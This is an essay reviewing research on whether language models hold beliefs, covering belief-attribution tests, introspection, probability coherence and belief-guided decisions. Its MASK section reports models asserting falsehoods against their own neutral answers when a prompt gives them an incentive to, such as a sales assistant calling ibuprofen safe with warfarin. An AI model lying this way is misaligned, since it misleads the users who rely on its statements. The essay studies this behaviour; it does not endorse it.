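If models fail because they check the claim, the failure should depend on how the user words the belief. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models KaBLE's 1,000 statements, half of them false. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident". For each expression, they subtracted the models' accuracy on false statements from their accuracy on true ones.

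The gap was 28 percentage points with "believe", 50 with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". It reversed with "seriously doubt", where the models did 14 points worse on true claims than on false ones. Fact-checking would produce this reversal, because someone who seriously doubts a true claim is mistaken, so a model that checks the claim will tend to answer no.

The models' reasoning also suggests that they sometimes answer whether a claim is true when asked whether a user believes it. Asked about a user who "supposes" that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It listed the historical errors and answered no. An automated judge sorted 9,000 chains of thought and found explicit fact-checking in 42.9%. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25.1% of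 the time if the chain explicitly checked the facts and 75.8% of the time if it didn't.

Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that this is only a correlation, because some feature of a prompt might cause both the checking and the wrong answer. So they added an instruction that either required fact-checking or told the model that fact-checking wasn't its job. The table gives the average accuracy on false claims, in per cent.

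| User's expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

They conclude that the models can report a user's belief but often do the wrong task. That seems right for the models that improved most. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 33% of false beliefs without the instruction and 96% with it. Gemma 3 27B hardly had the problem, acknowledging 97% without the instruction.

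The instruction is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because yes is always the right answer. A model that repeated the user's words would get full marks without understanding anything about belief. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for option A but not a preference for saying yes. They address this better in another experiment, where they weakened the links through which the answer draws directly on the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether false claims were true, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, whereas a general leaning towards yes should have lowered it much more. None of the other nine models improved clearly, and the researchers tested no closed frontier models.

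Models could also make the opposite mistake and take a report of someone's belief as evidence about the world. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models accepted 65,778 false statements written in 19 styles. Statements like "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive, while those like "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most. The models therefore gave less weight to a reported belief than to a claim presented as settled. That is reasonable, although a sensible person would not accept the false claim in either form.

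### Moore's paradox and a woman called Robin

KaBLE's questions are about a belief that the user has stated. It takes a subtler grasp of belief to see what is wrong with "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", the sentence behind Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Anshun Asher Zheng and colleagues gave such sentences to eleven models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families and to Claude Haiku 5.5, running each model with its reasoning mode off and on.

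They picked 200 propositions about everyday objects from candidates that a language model had generated, and made three sentences from each. For "The side gate is closed", these were:

- the Moorean sentence, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"
- a coherent one, "The side gate is closed, but that's okay"
- a contradiction, "The side gate is closed, but it isn't"

In the prompt, someone called Robin sincerely said each sentence, and the models had to judge whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often. People rank the three in the same order. Only Haiku with reasoning on departed from this order.

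A model might have memorised that sentences ending "but I don't believe that" are bad. Zheng and colleagues checked this by rewording the second half or putting other material between the halves, and no model family accepted the new versions more often than the original. Then they kept the original sentence and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because someone who reads a line aloud isn't claiming that it's true.

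Acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. The researchers ran two controls in case the classroom had made the models more lenient about everything Robin said. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of a Moorean sentence that wasn't on the worksheet, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them.

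The next experiment asked whether these judgements come from thinking about Robin's state of mind. The researchers described 12 situations that differ in the facts, in what Robin's evidence shows, in what she believes and in what she is doing. They first used each model as a speaker, asking how likely Robin would be to say each of four sentences in each situation. They then used it as a listener, telling it what Robin had said and asking how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow Bayes' rule:

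L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here S(u | s) is the probability that Robin would say sentence u in situation s, P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and L(s | u) is how likely it is after she says u. If Robin would never say u in some situation, S is zero there, so L is zero too, however likely the situation was beforehand.

In one situation, Robin checks the gate and it looks closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. As speakers, most of the models had her say that the gate isn't closed, and ruled out "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that." As listeners, the same models accepted that Robin could have said the Moorean sentence in that situation. Without reasoning, listeners allowed 2% to 34% of the situations that speakers from the same model family had excluded, depending on the family. With reasoning, they allowed 27% to 58%.

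Most models imagined Robin as a speaker who follows the belief norm of assertion, which means she asserts only what she believes, even when her own evidence points the other way. Stella taught evolution because the evidence supported it, although she didn't believe it. As listeners, the models allowed that a speaker might, like Stella, assert something she doesn't believe.

The models' written reasoning suggests where their judgements come from. When the Moorean sentence had no context, the models cited Moore's paradox, or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, in 70% of the chains of thought and then rejected the sentence. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly say. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Zheng and colleagues treat it only as further behaviour, but it fits their conclusion that the models learned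 the paradox as a fact about sentences. The comparison with people covered only the ranking, so it doesn't show how closely people's answers as speakers and listeners agree.

Robin is a fictional human, and all the questions concerned what she said or might say. The experiment therefore tests whether models grasp the link between assertion and belief, not what the models themselves believe. Knowing the rule about Moorean sentences isn't necessary for having beliefs, since small children have beliefs without knowing it. Nor is it sufficient, since a logic textbook can state the rule without believing anything. The results still matter for interpreting a model's statements about itself, because they show that models have learned what a person who asserts something is supposed to believe.

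### Can a model report on itself?

People seem to have a way of knowing their own states that nobody else has, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. If models had privileged access, "I believe that ibuprofen is risky" could carry information about the model that an outsider would struggle to get any other way.

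Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for introspection by comparing two models. They asked the first model to predict its own behaviour on a given prompt, such as the second character of its answer or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. They then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to check the prediction. The second model also had to predict the first model's behaviour, and both models were trained on the same number and mix of examples of that behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does, it is probably using information that the examples don't contain.

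Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, general ability can't explain the difference. More training didn't eliminate the difference, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

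The models also learned more than their training examples contained. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. The training examples included only the most likely answer to each question, yet the probabilities that the trained models gave for their own answers were much closer to the real ones than the other models' estimates were. In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

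This is decent evidence of privileged access, but to something quite limited. Before it was trained for the task, GPT-4o scored 32.6%, roughly the score from always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally computing its next word and then identifying a property of that word, which would explain why it fails on long answers.

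A more direct test of belief was to have models predict whether Llama would change its answer if the user said "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Llama had no advantage in predicting itself, though it should have had one if it knew how firmly it held its beliefs.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out another difficulty with comparing two models. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its answers may match its own behaviour better simply because similar models give similar answers. They therefore looked for very similar models, such as versions of one model trained the same way from different random starting points. They also did not train the models further, because they wanted to find out whether models can introspect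 without extra training.

They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" (an invented example). They measured each of 21 models' preference between the two sentences directly:

Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If a model gives the first sentence eight times the probability of the second, Δ is about 2.1 in natural logarithms. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better and calculated a similar score from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model's answers draw on its own knowledge of grammar, they should track its own Δ more closely than the Δ of a nearly identical model.

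A model's verbal answers predicted its own directly measured preferences no better than they predicted those of a copy trained from a different starting point. The answers and the preferences were both mostly right, but they correlated only weakly, never above 0.25 even within one model. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word in a text, gave the same result, even for strings of random words, where no answer was correct and the models had little reason to agree.

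The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues asked trained models what they would do, while Song and colleagues asked untrained models which sentence was better English. Because the second question was about English, a model could answer it from what grammar books say without using its own preferences, much as models answered questions about a user's belief from the facts. The result still shows that a model's considered answer can differ from the preferences that guide its writing, but it would be stronger evidence against introspection if the question had been about the model.

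One test did ask models about themselves, using sampling temperature. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could work out its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a follow-up in which models judged whether their temperature had been high or low. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models that judged the same sentences. Apparently they relied on what high-temperature sentences generally look like. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It adds that people have similar trouble, since participants in 1970s experiments confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

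### What "I believe" adds

Suppose the model has told the man that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin. He asks whether it believes that, and it says yes. How much this should raise his confidence that the model has the belief depends on how often it would say yes without having it:

odds after the yes = odds before × P(yes | belief) / P(yes | no belief)

Suppose a model has asserted a claim and is then asked whether it believes it. The questioner starts out 50% confident that it does (all the figures here are invented). If the model would say yes 95% of the time when it believes the claim and 90% of the time when it doesn't, a yes raises the questioner's confidence to about 51%. If the model would say yes only 19% of the time when it doesn't believe the claim, a yes raises that confidence to about 83%.

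On the evidence so far, most cases are close to the first example. Models have learned that people are supposed to believe what they assert, so a model that had asserted the claim would very likely say yes when asked if it believed it, whether or not it did. Models also tend to answer questions about belief by checking the facts, and the same facts produced the original warning. Privileged access would make the yes more informative. But the best evidence for such access concerns short answers from models with special training, and the access disappeared when the question was whether an answer would survive a challenge.

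Failing a test of privileged access doesn't prove that a model lacks the belief. A person who says "I believe that ibuprofen is risky" has usually thought about ibuprofen, and any pharmacist could have predicted the answer. On well-known facts, two models will agree about the drug and about what each of them would say, so comparing them can't show whether either holds the belief. This is why Song and colleagues focused on 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed.

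A *no* can be more useful. If the model has just written the faith healer's speech for the novelist and then says it doesn't believe any of it, it has at least separated the healer's lines from what it asserts as the assistant. Most models drew this distinction when Robin read from her worksheet. In everyday English, "I believe the pharmacy closes at six" often expresses less confidence than "The pharmacy closes at six". The first sentence sounds as if it reveals more about the speaker, but it may give the man slightly less reason to expect the pharmacy to be open at half past five.

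## Repeating, rewording and pressing the question

The man with the headache learns very little from a single yes to "Do you believe it?", but he can also reword his question about ibuprofen, ask about something that follows from the answer, or insist that the model is wrong. If the model believes that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, its answers should stay consistent. Several tests of belief in language models rely on this expectation.

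### Rewording a question and editing an answer

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into measurements. They trained models with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, to judge claims or answer short questions.

The first measure, paraphrase consistency, is how often two wordings of the same question get the same answer. On questions such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?", the models scored 69.5%. On another set, built from a database of facts about people, they scored 25.8%.

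Researchers also tested whether models' answers followed from each other. A model that correctly accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "A viper has a brain", and the models got such inferences right 85.6% of the time. Likewise, a model that denies that vipers have brains should deny that they are vertebrates. The models did this only 16.5% of the time, which suggests that they had often learned the two facts separately.

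Hase and colleagues then adjusted the models' weights until a wrong answer became right, and checked what else had changed. On the first set of questions, paraphrase consistency for the corrected answers rose from 61% to about 95%. The models were right about claims that followed from a corrected one 75.5% of the time. But the edits also changed unrelated answers. Correcting a model's answer about which award the chemist Mary Good received shouldn't change its answer about where she studied, yet the models kept their answers to such neighbouring questions only 48% of the time. When the researchers mapped which edits changed which other answers, the connections looked essentially random. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

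Editing is a better test of a belief state than rewording, because it bears on Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. For the ibuprofen warning, a good result would be an edit that changes the packing list but not the model's advice about sunburn. Since the edit changes the weights, this result would also support treating the model, rather than any one instance, as the believer.

### When the user says otherwise

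*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) adds a user's opinion to the prompt. It presents each of 2,000 true claims from a fact-checking dataset in three ways. The user says they know the claim is correct, says they know it is incorrect, or, in a neutral prompt, says they don't know. The model has to agree or disagree with the user in the first two cases and give its own verdict in the neutral one.

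A model that believes the ibuprofen warning should agree with a user who affirms it and disagree with a user who denies it. A model that agrees with both is just following the user. The assertion rate is the share of claims on which the model gives both users the same verdict, right or wrong.

Lee and Chowdhary tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI and separated the claims each model had judged correctly in the neutral prompt from those it had got wrong. Most of the models were more consistent on the claims they had got wrong. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to people who are most certain where they know least, but the result may be partly due to their measure. It compares only the two prompts in which the user expresses an opinion, so a model that called a claim false in the neutral prompt and true in both of the others counts as consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more accurate than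 in the neutral prompt whichever opinion the user expressed, so it is hard to see why its neutral answer should be the one that shows what it believes.

Confidence is somewhat better evidence of a belief state. Under the neutral prompt, o3-mini averaged about 89% confidence on claims it later stuck to and 71% on those it gave up. We would expect this if stronger credences resisted pressure better. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, averaging 71% on claims it stuck to and 76% on those it gave up.

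### Probabilities that should fit together

Researchers also test whether a model's credences are coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models how likely various kinds of weather and political events were. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

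If A is rain and B is cold, a day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without rain. The probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold, should therefore equal zero. When the probabilities given by each of the four models were combined in sums like this, the results differed from zero, and they differed more when a sum had more positive than negative terms. People's errors follow the same pattern. The larger model in each family came closer to zero.

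These errors don't show that nothing coherent lies behind the answers. Zhu and Griffiths favour a theory, developed for people, on which there is a coherent underlying probability θ. The speaker estimates it from N mental samples, and a prior expectation of strength β pulls the answer towards one half:

average answer = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose N is 8 and β is 1, and the underlying probabilities are 50% for rain, 20% for cold without rain, and 70% for one or the other. These probabilities are coherent, but the average answers are 50%, 26% and 66%, and the sum comes to 0.10 instead of zero. So a coherent state could produce incoherent reports. However, Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory based on simple noise predicts much the same pattern. A model that answers 50% to everything would also produce much the same pattern, though we would hardly say it had careful opinions about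 the weather.

In the English questions of *OptimismBench* (2026), three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, never made the basic mistake of rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. But they put the probabilities in the wrong order in 29% to 33% of cases where a probability should rise or fall steadily as a dose increases.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured incoherence as the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for either. Someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each range at those prices, and sold a bet paying $1 on the two ranges together, would gain 3.34 cents whatever the stock did. The bets were hypothetical, and whether a model's choices fit its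 stated probabilities is a separate question. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the user added "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and some irrelevant remarks increased its incoherence about tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently work out a coherent set of probabilities when given the questions together, which is weak evidence that its weights already contained one. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of responses and may not correspond to "true" beliefs.

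A model can also fail these tests in two ways, by giving unstable answers or by giving stable ones that don't fit together. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two in seven recent models. In some of the questions, a model read reports of a claim X together with the past record of the source. It gave the probability of X directly and, in separate conversations, the probabilities from which that answer should follow:

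P(X) = P(careful) × P(X | careful) + P(careless) × P(X | careless)

If a model thinks the source is 70% likely to be careful, and gives X a 90% chance if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless, then it should answer 78% when asked directly how likely X is. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger average gaps, equal to each other in size. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's persisted, so averaging over rewordings would help much more with GLM than with Gemini. All the evidence was in the prompt, so even the best scores measure how a model uses text in its context window, not what it believed beforehand.

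Credences should also change in the right way when evidence comes in. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of having models update on evidence and measured how far the results departed from Bayes' rule, a distance they call the information processing gap. Some methods came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the latter often did better at the task.

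This can happen because Bayes' rule only works out what a set of probabilities implies. Suppose a model is 90% confident that ibuprofen is harmless with warfarin, and wrongly treats an alarming trial result as only 1.2 times as likely if the combination is harmful. Applying the rule correctly leaves the model 88% confident in a false claim. So a model can be more coherent and less accurate. The results also mean that a model can reach different credences from the same evidence, depending on how the researcher presents it. Even the rule for updating may be part of a role the model is playing, since *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models accurately follow various non-Bayesian rules when prompted to.

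### The MASK benchmark

A model could warn about ibuprofen however the question is worded and still deny the risk when it has an incentive to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known truth value, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%".

For each example in MASK, the model gets a pressure prompt, written by people to give it an incentive to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass, or continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. The model also answers three separate neutral prompts about the same proposition and, if the proposition can be settled with a yes or no, two further questions about related details. A model whose neutral answers disagree, or show that it doesn't know, counts as having "no belief"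 about the proposition, and nothing it says under pressure is counted as a lie.

Another language model reads the replies and records which answer, if any, each one commits to. A program then compares these answers. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time.

MASK counts a lie if the model's answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and an inaccurate belief if the neutral answer is false. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie, so evasive replies and cases of no belief count as honest. The accuracy score is the share of examples in which the neutral answer matches the truth.

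Suppose the pressure prompt makes the model a sales assistant for a painkiller company, and a customer on warfarin asks about ibuprofen. If the model commits to an answer both times, four results are possible.

| Neutral answer (B) | Answer to the customer (S) | Is S true? | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | risky | Yes | Honest | Accurate |
| risky | safe | No | Lie | Accurate |
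| safe | safe | No | Honest | Inaccurate |
| safe | risky | Yes | Lie | Inaccurate |

A test of truthfulness would pass the first and last rows, whereas MASK's honesty score passes the first and third. In the last row, the customer gets the right advice, but MASK counts it as a lie. Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution, would be scored as lying in every lesson.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No leading model for which they give a full breakdown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many replies were evasive and some models had no stable belief. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

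Part of that second correlation may come from the rule about missing beliefs, since smaller models fail the consistency checks more often. Suppose a small model has no belief in 40 of 100 cases and lies in 30, while a large one has no belief in 5 and lies in 38. The small model gets the higher honesty score, 70% against 62%, although it lies in 50% of the cases where it has a belief and the large one lies in only 40%. Ren and colleagues also calculate a score that excludes cases without a belief, which is the fairer way to compare models of different sizes.

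Newer results cover only some models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an honesty score of 53.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, which rose to as much as 81.2% when the researchers altered the model's internal activity. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in a run of MASK's public questions on 12 models.

### Other explanations for a steady answer

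A model with a belief state should give consistent answers, but so should a well-ordered store of text. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a model as a knowledge base of simple statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe", from which its answers should follow. A database with a few rules of logic could pass the tests of rewording and entailment. Well-known facts also appear in the training text in many wordings. This may be why Hase and colleagues' models gave the same answer to rewordings 92% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong.

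Human memory is a store too, but it also guides what people do. A test that only asks questions can't show that a model's stored information does the same.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a game like twenty questions, in which a model secretly picks something and answers yes or no to the user's guesses. The training text doesn't contain the pick, so the model's answers can reliably fit a single choice only if something in the conversation keeps track of it. The models struggled, and their supposed picks shifted from turn to turn. A steady answer about Paris therefore doesn't show that a model can hold a belief steady through a conversation when its training text doesn't supply one.

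MASK also needs the neutral answer and the answer under pressure to come from the same believer, but the model gives them in response to separate prompts. If the believer is the instance, two believers disagree and neither has contradicted itself. If the believer is the persona, the neutral prompt probably brings out the default assistant, while the pressure prompt may bring out a salesman. MASK therefore has to assume that the belief belongs to the weights, or to an assistant that is still present while the model plays the salesman. One of MASK's six types of example supplies the facts in the instructions and, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), has no neutral questions. For that type, MASK assumes that the model believes what it has just read.

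*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related objection about an example of this type, in which the model seemed to treat the scenario as a fiction-writing exercise. An actor says false things without trying to fool anyone. Ren and colleagues left out silly and obviously fictional scenarios for this reason. But they didn't check whether the model intended to deceive, which their definition of lying requires. They built that intent into the scenarios instead.

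After GPT-4o replied under pressure, MASK asked it a follow-up question designed to take it out of its role. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The follow-up came in the same conversation, so it avoids the problem of comparing separate instances. But GPT-4o could have disowned a false statement just by checking the facts, without any memory of having disbelieved the statement when it wrote it.

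Someone who trusts MASK can reply that content alone doesn't explain why an answer changes under pressure. Ibuprofen affects bleeding in the same way whoever is asking, and the reasons for the warning are the same in both prompts. The model wasn't simply ignorant either, since it gave the warning when asked neutrally. So if it tells the customer that ibuprofen is safe, the explanation must be something about the system and its situation.

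This reply is right, and it is why MASK measures something that checking statements against the medical literature can't. But the model need not have believed one thing and said another. It might continue one prompt as a salesman would and the other as a leaflet would, with no single view of ibuprofen behind both. To favour the first explanation, we would need signs that the correct answer still had an effect while the model gave the false one. For example, a salesman who knew about the danger might discourage the customer from asking his doctor, whereas one who thought ibuprofen was safe would have no reason to. MASK compares only the answers to the proposition, so it would score the two salesmen alike.

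## Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

MASK compares one assertion with another, but a belief state should also affect what a system chooses. The man with the headache may well take ibuprofen if he thinks it has a one in a million chance of making him bleed, but probably won't if he thinks the chance is one in twenty. If a model puts a risk at 5% but would have recommended the same thing at 50%, the stated 5% is not evidence of a belief that guides its recommendations.

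Choices depend on preferences as well as beliefs, so they don't reveal beliefs on their own. A model might leave ibuprofen off a packing list because it assigns a high probability to bleeding, or because it assigns a low probability but treats bleeding as too serious to risk. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by specifying in the prompt how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, then checking whether the model's decisions match the probabilities it states elsewhere.

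### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) build such a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* using a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from several observed outputs. They suppose a model has a single degree of belief, z, about each case, and ask how well z predicts everything the model states and decides about that case. An interpretationist would count good predictions as evidence of belief.

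The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether the average answer would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

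The experiment covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model gave 16 outputs per case, one for each of 16 prompts, nearly all of which asked for reasoning before the answer. The prompts about the patients were as follows.

| Type of output | Prompts | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Give the probability of kidney disease |
| Rough probability | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or pick a range of percentages |
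| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Screen or not, when a missed case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a false alarm |

The last three rows contain matched triplets, which put the same decision in different words. Take the 20% threshold, the bet that wins 4 points, and the missed case that costs four times a false alarm. If the patient is ill with probability z, a model that wants points and dislikes costs should say yes when:

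Threshold: z ≥ 0.2

Bet: 4z − (1 − z) ≥ 0, so z ≥ 0.2

Costs: 4z ≥ 1 − z, so z ≥ 0.2

In the third line, 4z is the expected loss from not screening and 1 − z is the expected loss from screening. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, the bet gains half a point on average, and the expected loss is 0.7 with screening and 1.2 without. For a patient with a 10% chance, the bet loses half a point on average, and the expected loss is 0.9 with screening and 0.4 without. So the model should say yes to all three prompts for the first patient and no to all three for the second.

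Real models are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder let the probability of saying yes rise gradually with z:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model outputs yes, and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, z / (1 − z). The slope β, which must be positive, sets how sharply the choice depends on the belief. The model is equally likely to output yes or no when z is at the threshold, logit⁻¹(−α/β). Each of the 13 decision prompts has its own α and β.

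In an invented example with β = 3 and α = 4.16, the threshold is 20%. The model says yes 8% of the time when z is 10% and 83% of the time when z is 30%. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.69, the threshold is still 20%, but the model says yes 40% of the time when z is 10% and 57% of the time when z is 30%, so its choice depends only weakly on its belief.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's stated probability is a noisy measurement of z, with z as its average. This fixes the scale of z. They also assume that the 16 outputs are independent once z is known, so z has to account for everything the outputs have in common.

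### How well one number predicts

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other settings from some of the cases and held back others. For each held-back case, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the probability answers.

One measure of success is concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases that a model treated differently, such as a patient it screened and one it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices depended on z in the right direction, but weakly and with a lot of noise, as in the second example above. Letting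 z be two numbers instead of one, or letting the curves bend more freely, made almost no difference to the predictions.

For the best models, the stated probability alone is enough to achieve most of this success. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from that number and compared the result with inferences from all the other outputs, counting only concordance above chance (0.5). For example, if the other outputs gave 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share recovered would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. The actual share was over 90% for the best models but considerably lower for weak ones, so asking a weak model for a percentage is a poor way to predict its decisions.

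Many weak models also needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold, though this framing effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Distorted stated probabilities can't explain the effect, because if a model wrote 30% whenever its belief was 20%, its threshold would appear too high by the same amount in all three framings. Reluctance to gamble could explain it, and Smolin and Wilder don't say whether that would be irrational. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, so converting them into a number or a bet adds errors.

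Predictions for strong models also carried over to new situations. In a stricter test, all three framings had to share one α and one β, and the equation used the threshold that the prompt implied, τ:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The researchers estimated α and β from two domains and two framings, then predicted decisions in the third domain under the third framing. For the most capable models, the ranking stayed nearly perfect and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, so a model's decisions about screening patients could help predict its bets on werewolves.

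### When a stated probability leaves something out

In February 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues set a more demanding standard in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They hold that a stated probability describes a belief only if it meets two conditions. It must be a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in deciding. It must also be action-guiding, meaning that the model's choices shift systematically as the probability changes.

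The first condition has a consequence that researchers can check:

Pr(action | stated probability, outcome) = Pr(action | stated probability)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If the 30% reflected all the information the model used in its diagnoses, about 12 of those 40 should have the disease. If 15 of them have it, compared with 15 of the other 60, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

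A program that gave random probabilities and made random diagnoses would meet the first condition, so a second is needed. It requires that as the stated probability of disease rises, the model moves towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues don't assume particular preferences, so both cautious and bold models can pass. They prove that if a model meets both conditions, some roughly rational agent who actually held the stated beliefs could have made the same choices.

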